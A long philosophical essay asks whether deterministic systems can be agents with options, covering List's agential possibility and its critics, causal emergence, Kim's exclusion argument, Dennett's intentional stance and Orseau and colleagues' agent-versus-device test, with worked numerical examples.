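Let A be the state of sitting down to breakfast and liking both coffee and tea, B the state of reaching for the coffee, and C the state of reaching for the tea. Someone in A may be in physical state p1 or p2, which might differ only in the positions of a few ions. Each physical state has one successor, so the physics is deterministic. But A has two, because one of the physical states leads to B and the other to C.

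List defines possibility at each level in the same way. Something is physically possible at a time if it happens in some lawful physical history that matches the actual one up to that time. It is agentially possible if it happens in some agent-level history that matches the actual one up to that time. In the model, B and C are both agentially possible at breakfast, even though only one is physically possible.

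List's definition holds the whole agent-level past fixed, not just the present state, which removes some of the branching. For instance, the observer of the three-state cycle who could not tell state 1 from state 2 needed only two records to predict the rest, so under this definition that system branches only at the start.

The mathematical result is undisputed. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield reached it independently, and Wright (2022), a critic of List's view, accepts it in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*. The disagreement is about whether agential possibility is the kind of possibility that matters.

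### How size makes room for branching

Suppose a system has ten components, each on or off, and therefore 1,024 physical states. An agent-level description that uses only three bits distinguishes eight states, each corresponding to an average of 128 physical states. Adding an eleventh component doubles that average to 256. If the description of the original system uses all ten bits instead, each agent-level state corresponds to exactly one physical state, which has only one successor because the system is deterministic. The same holds for a deterministic system of any size, so a full description of one never branches.

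The hidden states do produce branching in the following case. The ten components form a ring, and at each step every component takes the value of its neighbour on the right. An observer watches three adjacent positions. At each step, two of the values she sees were already in view, and the third comes from a position she couldn't see. That value could be on or off, so her record has two possible continuations. After seven steps she has seen all the hidden values. From then on the values repeat, and her record determines everything that follows.

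The seven two-way forks give 128 different histories, one for each hidden state. No rule could give more, because each starting state of a closed deterministic system leads to only one history. A ring of a hundred components watched through the same three positions would fork 97 times, so more components allow more branching as long as the description doesn't grow with them.

Hidden components don't guarantee branching, though. If every component simply keeps its value, the three-bit description never branches, even with a billion hidden components. And a single component can be enough if its state is a real number, with endlessly many digits. For example, suppose we record only whether x in the logistic map is below or above one half. The records of the runs that start at 0.3000 and 0.3001 first differ at the twelfth step. Every sequence of "below" and "above" occurs for some starting value,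 so at this level of description a one-line equation has two possible continuations at every step, yet it would be strange to conclude that the equation makes choices.

### Should the physical past count?

Several critics accept the model but deny that it gives anyone a choice. They argue that a person at breakfast who is in A is also in either p1 or p2, and if she is in p1, she is going to reach for the coffee.

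*Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (Gebharter, 2020) builds this objection into a probabilistic model with three possible physical histories, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At the first two times, the first history puts the agent in state 0, and the other two put her in state 1. At the third time, the first two histories put her in state 0, and the last puts her in state 1. If she is in state 1 at the second time, she must be in one of the last two histories. She then has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of moving to state 0 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of staying in state 1, so both states seem open to her. But a deterministic world is always in one particular physical state. Once Gebharter gives the actual history a probability of 1, only one next state is possible, whichever history it is. He concludes that the model may explain why an agent who doesn't know her own physical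 state feels free, but does not show that she is free.

List answers objections of this kind in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He argues that saying the physical state would settle what happens next only repeats that the physics is deterministic. Indeterminism at the agent level means the agent-level past doesn't determine the agent-level future, which is true whatever the physical state is. He adds that there may be no bottom level to appeal to. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

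List is right that the branching does not depend on anyone's ignorance. A scientist who knew the person was in p1 would still have to agree that A can lead to B or to C. But this is a fact about everyone who might be in A, and it doesn't follow that both futures are open to the person in p1.

In *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument* (2020), Jonathan Birch says he thinks List's definition of possibility assumes what List needs to prove. Under that definition, only the agent-level past limits what an agent can do, but incompatibilists and compatibilists disagree about whether the physical past limits it too. Birch therefore leaves that question open at first and treats a possible world as a pair of histories, one physical and one agent-level. He then proposes a bridging principle that a world is open to an agent only if both its histories are accessible from the actual ones.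 In the breakfast model, C comes only with p2, and p2 isn't accessible from p1, so under this principle the person in p1 can't reach for the tea.

With this principle, Birch can apply van Inwagen's argument across the physical and agent levels. He redefines Np to mean that no future in which p is false is agentially possible. This makes Beta valid, since if p and "if p then q" are true in every accessible world, so is q. He also needs a third premise, that nobody has a choice about which agent-level state each physical state realises. The original physical state, the laws and this mapping together entail what the agent does, so if none of the three could have been otherwise, the action couldn't have been either.

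List generally objects to arguments that cross levels. In *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, List (2019) calls van Inwagen's version a category mistake because it mixes physics with talk of what agents can do. This seems too strong. Birch points out that people sensibly say they can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating, and mutation is a physical event. In Cyr and Gilley's example, someone who put an electron in a particle collider by pressing a button had a choice about whether it was there. But Birch admits that a compatibilist can escape his argument by rejecting the bridging principle.

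Cyr and Gilley argue that List implicitly gives up the fixity of the past or of the laws, which he hoped to avoid. They imagine a video game in which the player's situation could come from either of two states of the code, each leading to a different outcome. A player who discovered which state the code was in would be right to think that only one outcome was available to her. Similarly, for the person in p1 to reach for the tea, either the physical past would have to have been different, so that she was in p2, or the laws would have to lead from p1 to a different outcome.

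His remarks on the word "can" come close to admitting it. He borrows the linguist Angelika Kratzer's idea that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. A traveller can get from London to Paris by plane in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. List thinks that when we ask whether Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of every particle in his past. If so, List belongs with the compatibilists who allow the past to vary. He adds that only the physical details may vary, while everything that a theory of behaviour would mention stays the same. That is more principled than letting the past vary freely, but Cyr and Gilley can still ask why those details shouldn't count.

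### Forks without agents

More basically, even if List is right about agent-level branching, it can't be the threshold between agents and everything else, because branching also occurs in systems that nobody regards as agents. List's own example in *Mechanical Choices* (2023) is the Earth's atmosphere. In classical physics every air molecule moves deterministically, but a forecaster who works with temperatures can say only that a warmer day makes a thunderstorm more likely. The atmosphere therefore branches at the forecaster's level. So does a tossed coin if we describe it as "spinning in the air" and leave out its speed and angle.

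List doesn't claim that indeterminism at the coarser level is enough for free will. He also requires intentional agency and mental causation, meaning that a person's intentions make the difference to what she does. He distinguishes the indeterminism of a coin toss, which is a matter of chance, from that of a decision, which consists in having more than one option. But the formal model doesn't represent this distinction. Its diagram of a choice between coffee and tea could equally represent a coin landing heads or tails. Something else has to make a state in the diagram the state of an agent before the states that can follow it count as her options.

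The objection from luck applies to List as well as to Steward, since nothing in A explains why B follows and not C. List replies with the example of Martin Luther, who refused to retract his criticism of the Church and is supposed to have said that he could do no other. In List's view, Luther could have retracted, but only refusing fitted his convictions, and he refused because of them. This is a reasonable description if nearly all the physical states that could realise Luther's state of mind lead to refusal. If 127 out of 128 do, his convictions explain the refusal very well. But in the one remaining state he retracts against everything he believes, which looks more like a malfunction than a valuable alternative. The branching therefore contributes less when the agent's reasons control what happens more firmly.

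### Why List thinks agents need options

List believes in options mainly because the sciences of behaviour can't do without them. He describes asking one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asking another to take him to King's Cross. Both drivers get him there. It would be extremely hard to say what the two journeys have in common in physical terms, since the brains, cars and routes all differ. It is easy once we suppose that each driver understood the request, had a reason to comply and chose to do so. Anthropologists, economists and psychologists disagree about how rational people are, but List observes that they all explain behaviour this way.

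List turns this into an argument with two premises. The first is that our best explanations of human behaviour require choice-making agents, and nothing else in science conflicts with their existence. The second is that when a scientific explanation requires something, and nothing else in science conflicts with its existence, we have good reason, at least for now, to think it is real. List points out that unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics either, and nobody concludes that it doesn't exist. The breakfast model supports the claim of no conflict by showing how options could coexist with deterministic physics.

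The argument is persuasive for agency in general. It gives a reason to treat the taxi drivers, but not the atmosphere, as agents, because meteorologists can explain storms without referring to goals. If it works, it also makes agency compatible with deterministic physics. Wright mainly objects that the theories List relies on, such as decision theory, explain what people do but not whether they deserve blame for it, so the options in those theories may not be enough to support moral responsibility. This is a serious objection to a theory of free will, but it matters much less for agency, because Wright agrees that such options are enough to explain behaviour.

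It is less clear that the explanations need options in List's sense, where the same agent-level past could have led to something else. Gideon Rosen has asked whether it would be enough for agents to imagine several options when only one is possible. List replies that decision theorists already separate the options someone has from the ones she considers, so they can't mean only imagined ones. But the chess program has a third kind of option. Its options are the legal moves, which don't depend on what anyone imagines, and it would make any one of them if it selected that move. We explain why it took the bishop by saying that the search compared the capture with the other moves and scored it highest. This explanation requires several moves to compare, but it doesn't require that the program could have selected a different one with the same goal and the same way of scoring positions.

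List rejects a similar account of human freedom, on which "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have, if she had tried". He objects that the second claim can be true of an addict who is incapable of trying. This may well show that the addict isn't free, but she is still acting when she looks for the drug, works out how to pay for it and takes it. So an account of options can be too weak for freedom but strong enough for agency.

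List accepts that free will of the kind he defends, which requires real forks, would not exist if psychologists found laws that fixed each person's next action from their beliefs, desires and circumstances. If agency requires real forks too, as he suggests in *Agential possibilities*, there would be no agents either, which is awkward because people would go on planning, choosing and correcting their mistakes exactly as before. Whether the chess program's future branches depends on how we describe the program. If we say only that it is trying to win from this position, the description fits many versions of the code, which would make different moves, so its future branches. If we add how deep it searches and how it scores positions, the branching may disappear. The machine is the same under both descriptions, and it pursues its opponent's king just as effectively.

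*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, rather than whether its underlying algorithms are indeterministic or its behaviour is unpredictable. By that test, a deterministic program could qualify, and adding more code would help only if it produced behaviour that we couldn't explain well without attributing goals and options to the program.

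## Whether adding components can add agency

The sceptics who see no agency in x' = 2x, or in a billion such equations, argue that if n equations don't make an agent, n + 1 don't either, so no number of them will. This composition argument doesn't depend on determinism. It would also apply to a system with random parts, since a die doesn't act toward anything either. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) describes a version about physics, in which atoms have no agency and so, it seems, there are no agents.

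### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made an early version of the argument in his *Monadology* of 1714. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would into a mill. Inside they would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machines.

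Leibniz's mill was about perception rather than action. Whether a machine perceives anything may depend on an inner experience that no visitor could see, but a visitor could see much of what the machine does. Someone walking through an enlarged chess program, for example, could watch its whole search. The psychologist William James described a visible difference in behavior in an 1890 passage quoted by Quanta Magazine. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, and Romeo moves straight toward Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it while Romeo climbs over. If agency consists in behaving like Romeo, inspecting the parts one at a time is a poor way to look for it. The mill remains a difficulty for anyone who thinks that having a goal requires feeling something.

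### Linear equations and exclusive-or

The composition argument assumes that a whole can't have a property that all its parts lack. Two small cases show when this is true.

Here, an equation is linear if its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six, so two linear steps make one linear step. With many variables, each step is a table of weights called a matrix, and applying matrix A and then matrix B is the same as applying the single matrix BA. One linear step can therefore do anything that a chain of a billion can. No such chain can act as a switch that stays off until its input passes some value, because doubling the inputs of a linear system always doubles its outputs.

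Adding equations does allow some new behavior. A single equation x' = ax can make a number grow, shrink, stay the same or change sign. The pair x' = −y and y' = x produces a four-step cycle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), which no single equation of this form can do. But the pair is still linear, and so is any larger set of such equations.

The other case uses threshold units, simple model neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. No single unit can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit with weights u and v and threshold t could. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t is greater than 0. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so u and v are each at least t. Then u + v is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit outputs 1 when both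 inputs are 1, although the correct output is 0.

Three units can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (OR), and the second outputs 1 only if both are (AND). The third subtracts the AND output from the OR output and outputs 1 if the result reaches a threshold of 1.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Last unit |
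|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So adding components can give a system a new kind of ability, but only if the components and the connections between them are suitable. Three threshold units with no connections between them still can't compute exclusive-or. A billion linear units feeding one threshold unit can't either, because the linear units reduce to a single weighted sum.

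This refutes the general pattern of the composition argument, but it leaves open whether agency is more like exclusive-or, which combining units can produce, or nonlinearity, which combining linear equations cannot. The question is open because agency has no agreed definition comparable to the table that defines exclusive-or. If agency only means returning to a target after a disturbance, a single linear equation may already have it. For example, if d is the gap between a room's temperature and the desired one, the rule d' = d/2 halves the gap at every step, whatever caused it. If agency requires finding a way round obstacles, the three-unit circuit doesn't have it, and neither does a staircase light with a switch at each end, which computes the same function.

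### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call a property of a whole emergent if, roughly, it is new at the level of the whole. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, distinguishes weak emergence, in which describing a system at a higher level lets us explain or predict more, from strong emergence, which adds something new to the world. *Event ontology in quantum mechanics and downward causation* (2016) describes strongly emergent properties as ones that appear at a certain level of physical complexity, don't result from the parts or their relations, and have causal powers of their own over the parts. Exclusive-or is not strongly emergent, because anyone who knows the units and the wiring can work it out.

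Strong emergence can't turn a set of deterministic equations into an agent, because the equations already fix every component's next value. A new power that appeared with the billionth component would either leave those values unchanged, and so have no effect, or alter them, in which case the equations would no longer describe the system. If such a system is an agent, its agency must be weakly emergent.

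### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level properties of this sort have no causal work left to do. His exclusion argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A higher-level state, such as wanting a coffee, depends completely on a physical state.
2. If a physical event, such as an arm movement, has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two bullets hitting a victim at once.
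4. So the desire isn't a further cause of the arm movement, in addition to the physical state.

The voltages are enough to produce the chess program's move, so the program's high score for taking the bishop seems to contribute nothing. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) reports a similar challenge to believers in top-down causes, that every high-level cause is also a configuration of microphysics. A theory of small grains of matter and the forces between them has no term for "planet", but those forces still determine a planet's orbit.

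The exclusion argument rules out the desire only as a separate cause. If wanting a coffee consists, on this occasion, in being in a certain physical state, then the desire and the state are one cause described in two ways. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, says that he scratched his nose because it itched, and sees no conflict between this and the fact that his nose consists of particles that obey physical laws. *Agency in Physics* (2020) likewise accepts that a person's moral values can explain her behaviour, even though they depend on her physical state. If the exclusion argument did rule out higher-level causes, it would rule out genes and temperatures as well as desires, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a large deterministic system can be an agent.

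### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a bolder reply, first published with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. He argues that a higher level of a system can have more causal power than the level below it, and that the difference is measurable in bits.

To measure effective information, an experimenter sets a system to each of its states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information is H(next state) − H(next state | present state), the uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know which state the experimenter chose. In a deterministic system, no uncertainty remains, so effective information equals the entropy of the next state.

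Consider a system in which states 1, 2 and 3 all go to state 1, and state 4 stays at 4. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is 1 with probability 3/4 and 4 with probability 1/4. Effective information is then

3/4 × log₂(4/3) + 1/4 × log₂(4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

If we group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B, then A goes to A and B goes to B. The experimenter chooses A and B equally often, and effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher than the four-state one, and Hoel calls this causal emergence.

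*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a noisy version of this example, in which states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to any of the three with equal probability. This version also scores 0.81 bits, because merging three states loses exactly as much information as randomizing transitions among them. The paper's deterministic example is a network of six AND gates, which scores 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits with the best grouping.

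A finite deterministic system can score higher at a coarser level only if it loses information by sending different states to the same successor. A reversible system can't do this, because every state has exactly one predecessor. For example, the four-state rule 1 → 3 → 4 → 2 → 1 scores 2 bits, and grouping its states into three can't score more than log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

Programs often turn different inputs into the same output. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and the logistic map sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84. The underlying physics may not lose information in this way. If the basic laws are deterministic and reversible, as Newton's are for many idealised systems, the information that a program erases survives in the motion of the atoms around it. A complete physical description would then have the highest possible score, and the program would show causal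 emergence only because we chose to treat its logic gates as the lowest level. Hoel accepts that reversible physics would leave no room for emergence at the most basic level, but he considers it an open question whether physics is reversible.

### The dispute over weighting

Aaronson thinks causal emergence is an artefact of how Hoel weights the states. In the example, choosing each detailed state equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, whereas Hoel's coarse calculation puts it there half the time. With consistent weights, A and B also score 0.81 bits and the gain disappears. Aaronson uses an example with eight states, seven of which go to state 1 while the other stays where it is. The detailed score is about 0.54 bits and Hoel's coarse score is 1 bit. He observes that anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group, so knowing only the group can't improve predictions.

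He is right about prediction, but Hoel answers that causation is a different matter. Jansma and Hoel point out in *Engineering Emergence* (2025) that someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. This is a sensible way to test a switch, but it makes the score depend partly on which comparisons we choose.

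Other critics object to grouping states that have different effects. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a detailed assessment of Hoel's theory, uses the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid that may have opposite effects on the heart, so raising the total has no definite effect until someone specifies how much of each to add. Hoel's method averages equally over all the detailed states in a group, and the paper argues that nothing in the system justifies equal weights. The four-state example avoids this problem because states 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, but Hoel's measure sometimes gives higher scores to groups whose members behave differently. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

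*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with two older ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient if it guarantees its effect, and necessary if the effect wouldn't occur without it. In the four-state example, state 2 is sufficient for state 1 to follow but not necessary, since states 1 and 3 also lead there. Group A is both sufficient and necessary for A to follow. This is true whatever weights we use, and it is the best part of Hoel's case. The system ended up in A because it started in A, and it made no difference that it started in state 2 in particular.

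The revised theory also has a score based on entropy, which is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is high if different causes have different effects. The four states score 1 + 0.41 − 1 = 0.41, and the grouping scores 1, or 0.81 with Aaronson's weights. With those weights, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the grouping scores higher only because the score divides those bits by the most each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. So the entropy version doesn't fully answer the complaint about normalisation. A reversible deterministic system still gains nothing under the new theory. Hoel replies that a reversible description with no noise would probably have to cover the entire universe, leaving nobody outside to intervene on it.

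Dewhurst thinks that the theory establishes only weak emergence. Setting a system to A also means setting it to some detailed state, so every higher-level intervention is also a lower-level one. On his reading, Hoel has found a way to identify useful and objective patterns, but "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". That seems right, and weak emergence may be enough for agency. It can be true that Romeo climbed the wall because he wanted to reach Juliet even if physics can account for every movement of his atoms.

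### Emergence without agency

Causal emergence is nevertheless a poor threshold for agency. In a thousand-state version of the four-state rule, 999 states go to state 1 and the last stays put. The detailed score falls to about 0.01 bits while the two-group score remains 1, so the gain is nearly as large as it can be for two groups, but the system does nothing except reset itself. Hoel told Quanta Magazine that rocks, tsunamis and planets may be causally emergent as well. Jansma and Hoel can also arrange states in rings so that exactly one grouping out of hundreds adds causal power, though nobody would call a ring of states an agent.

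In *Now published*, Hoel calls causal emergence necessary for free will, on the condition that a person's psychological states contribute more to their behaviour than the levels below do. Nobody has yet measured this in a brain. *Emergence* (2025) describes a study by Klein and colleagues of protein networks in more than 1,800 species, which found greater causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. However, the study measured which proteins interact, not how well the organisms pursue goals.

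*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) compares a smaller and a larger version of the brain of a simulated creature, or "animat". The animat moves left or right under falling blocks, and has to catch those three or six units wide and avoid those four or five wide. It succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time. The smaller brain is deterministic and has seven elements: two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. The larger version is built from 72 simple logic gates, with small clusters of gates performing the functions of the hidden units and motors. It behaves exactly like the smaller one.

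In the 72-gate version, the researchers found more integrated information at the cluster level than at the gate level. Integrated information, a measure from Tononi's theory of consciousness, is the extent to which a system's influence on itself exceeds that of its parts taken separately. They conclude that the full cause of an action can exist only at the cluster level. Even if one rejects their definition of a cause, the comparison shows that a system can have ten times as many components without any change in its ability to reach its goal.

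### Separate laws for the whole

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, agree that grouping states is not enough for agency. They prove that if a higher-level state is always a function of the parts, and the parts respond only to one another, their surroundings and that function, then deleting the higher level from the equations changes nothing. In their view, an agent needs a higher level with its own law. They call this the dual-laws model.

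For example, suppose the lower level stores two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, which define two functions. X adds a, and Y multiplies by b. The upper level holds a list of which functions to combine and in what order, and this list sets an equation for the lower level to satisfy. Suppose the equation requires X and Y to give the same result in either order. Starting from 1, multiplying and then adding gives 5, while adding and then multiplying gives 9. The difference of 4 is the error, and the lower level adjusts its numbers to remove it, for instance by changing b to 1, so that both orders give 3. The upper level's law then changes the list, which creates a new equation and a new error, and the lower level starts adjusting again.

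The values of a and b don't determine the list, so the list can change first and the numbers afterwards. Ohmura and colleagues equate the "I" that initiates an action with the law that changes the list. They say Kim confused the claim that physics is complete with the claim that each level is complete. A follow-up, *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback* (2026), adds that Kim didn't consider higher levels made up of many elements.

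But the independence depends on where we draw the line between levels. In any computer that ran the model, the list would be stored in memory as a pattern of voltages. If we count that memory as part of the lower level, the voltages determine the list, and Kim's argument applies again. If both laws are deterministic, the two levels together still have only one possible next state.

*Causal Stance* (2026) says that in this model causes pass only from the upper level to the lower one. This is in tension with Ohmura and colleagues' claim that the "I" draws on experience, because the upper level would then not be independent of events at the lower one. It would also be strange for an agent never to change its goals in response to what happened to it.

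The model is more convincing as a description of how a system is organised, with one part setting targets and another meeting them. That arrangement doesn't require non-determinism or great size. A timer that lowers a thermostat's target at eleven each night is a rudimentary example. The timer doesn't generate new goals, however, and Ohmura and colleagues rank generating goals above pursuing or switching them. They also concede that it is unclear how to test the model by intervening on the upper level of a real brain.

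### Wholes that solve problems their parts can't

In an essay in *Biological Theory*, the biologist Richard Watson argues that a system can have more agency than all its parts put together, without denying that its behaviour depends on theirs. He measures agency by how well the system resolves conflicts, or "frustrations", between its parts. This requires delayed gratification, which means accepting a short-term loss for a larger gain later.

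Suppose four parts, A, B, C and D, can each be 0 or 1, and each pair scores points when its two parts match. A and B score 3 points for matching, as do C and D, and the other four pairs score 1 each, so the maximum is 10. If A and B start at 0 and C and D start at 1, the system scores 6. Changing A to 1 would lose 3 points with B and gain only 2 with C and D. Changing any other part would also lose 3 and gain 2, so if parts change only when that immediately raises the score, the system stays at 6. If A is allowed to change anyway, the score drops to 5, but changing B as well then raises it to 10.

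A system following a deterministic rule can make that detour, though none of its parts could make it alone. This answers the composition argument better than exclusive-or does, because it concerns a capacity close to agency. James's Romeo does something similar when he turns away from Juliet to get round the wall. Watson adds that the ability belongs to the whole, rather than to its parts or designer, if it can come from experience that has changed how the parts affect one another. By that standard, the skill of a chess program with fixed code may belong mostly to its programmers. It is debatable whether a skill's origin matters to whether something is acting now, but either way, adding parts helps only if it gives the system more ways to resolve its conflicts.

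### A litre of air and a star

Size alone does not produce agency. Air is not an agent, although a litre of it at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² constantly interacting molecules, more than thirty times the number of neurons in all the human brains on Earth. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives statistical mechanics, the theory that connects molecules with temperature and pressure, as a typical case of causal emergence. Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* describes related work by Fernando Rosas and colleagues on levels that are closed, meaning that finer details don't improve predictions about them. Fluid flow is one example, since someone who knows the pressure and viscosity gains little from tracking each molecule. List's model instead requires a higher level at which the past leaves more than one future open. Air that meets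 a wall behaves like James's filings and goes wherever differences in pressure push it.

A star is a harder case because it regulates itself. If fusion in the Sun's core speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. Someone who thinks this is enough for a minimal kind of agency should say the same of a thermostat, which regulates temperature with a handful of parts, so the Sun's roughly 10⁵⁷ atomic nuclei add nothing to the case.

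We can see what is missing by taking something away. Dividing a litre of air with a partition doesn't change the temperature or pressure in either half, but if we remove one of the three threshold units, the other two can no longer compute exclusive-or as they were wired.

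## Definitions that ask what best explains a system's behaviour

A litre of air and a running chess program both have too many parts for anyone to track individually. We predict how the air will behave from its temperature and pressure, but we predict the program's moves by asking what a good player would do, which works even if we know nothing about its code. Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on this difference, and several groups of computer scientists have since turned his idea into definitions precise enough to calculate with.

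### Dennett's stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its materials. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

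In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett wrote that predicting a chess computer from the physical stance would be "a pointless and herculean labor, but it would work in principle". People usually take that stance only when the machine stops working, for instance because it isn't plugged in. The intentional stance is much quicker but less exact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, leaving about three out of thirty.

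None of this depends on whether the system is deterministic. Dennett says the physical method would work in principle, so he accepts that the computer's physics fixes its move, but he still treats the computer as a good subject for the intentional stance. He also imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by Laplace's method, from the particles up. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he says they would be missing "something perfectly objective" if they didn't also see us as having beliefs and desires. For example, they could calculate both of List's taxi journeys atom by atom without noticing that each driver went where the passenger asked.

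### When a pattern is real

If an agent is whatever we find it useful to treat as one, agency may seem to depend only on the observer. Dennett replies in *Real Patterns* with the example of a printed picture made of 900 black and white dots. The dots form five black bars, but random errors have changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending "ten rows of ninety: ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He thinks beliefs are real in this way, about as real as centres of gravity. When we apply the example to a person, the data are their behaviour, the short description is their beliefs and desires, and the exceptions are their lapses.

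A short description is not enough to make a system an agent. A million steps of the logistic map starting at 0.3 follow from one line of algebra, and Dennett points out that a computer's "random" numbers come from a routine only a few bits long. Any long run of a simple deterministic rule therefore contains a real pattern. For Dennett's idea to separate agents from other systems, a description in terms of goals has to do better than other descriptions.

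### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) made that comparison precise. It begins with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short, even if we can't predict the exact next move from it.

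In the formal version, an observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y and compares two families of explanation. A device follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer averages the probabilities that the members of each family give to the recorded outputs:

M_d = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

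Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce outputs y from inputs x, and π_u(y | x) is the same for an agent with goal u. The weights w, which add up to 1 within each family, express how plausible each member was beforehand. If the observer starts with even odds between the two families, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

If the outputs have an average probability of 0.02 under the family of agents and 0.005 under the family of devices, the system is an agent with probability 0.8. A family with many members can give each one only a little weight, so the formula penalises explanations that could have fitted almost any outputs.

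Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a maze with four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device could respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent tried to reach one of the balloons and could plan the shortest route. The table shows how well each family predicted the triangle's path, measured as the negative natural logarithm of M_d or M_g. Lower numbers are better.

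| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (shortest route 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

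The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means that the agents assigned its path about 940 times the probability the devices did. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the path of the wall-following triangle much better than any of the four goals does, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid the walls.

Two of the results show how much depends on the explanations that the observer allows. In the fifth row, Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals. Requiring a single goal raised the agents' score to 92.14, which is worse than the devices' score. In the last row, assigning equal probability to all four directions would have scored 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both families. The 92 per cent is therefore only a preference between two explanations, neither of which captured a pattern.

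The test also uses only a single path, and the experimenter could specify every move in it. A recording that played back the moves towards the magenta balloon would get the same score as a planner that worked them out. To tell them apart, someone would have to move the balloon and see whether the triangle followed it.

### How many situations it takes

This comparison gives the number of components a more definite role than the composition argument did. The device can face six kinds of cell and has four possible last moves, which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Picking out one rule takes log₂ 4²⁴ = 48 bits, while picking out one of four balloons takes 2 bits.

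That comparison favours the goals, because predicting moves from a goal also requires a map of the maze and a planner. The experiment supplied both without counting the bits needed to describe them. Suppose the map and planner together take 1,000 bits, an illustrative figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and the triangle always sees enough to follow the planner's route. A rule for n contexts then takes 2n bits, and a goal with its map and planner takes 1,002. The goal description is shorter when n is at least 502.

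A system doesn't have to be very large to face 502 contexts. Each further cell that the triangle can see multiplies the number by six:

| Cells in view | Contexts | Bits for the rule | Bits for goal, planner and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 48 | 1,002 |
| 2 | 144 | 288 | 1,002 |
| 3 | 864 | 1,728 | 1,002 |
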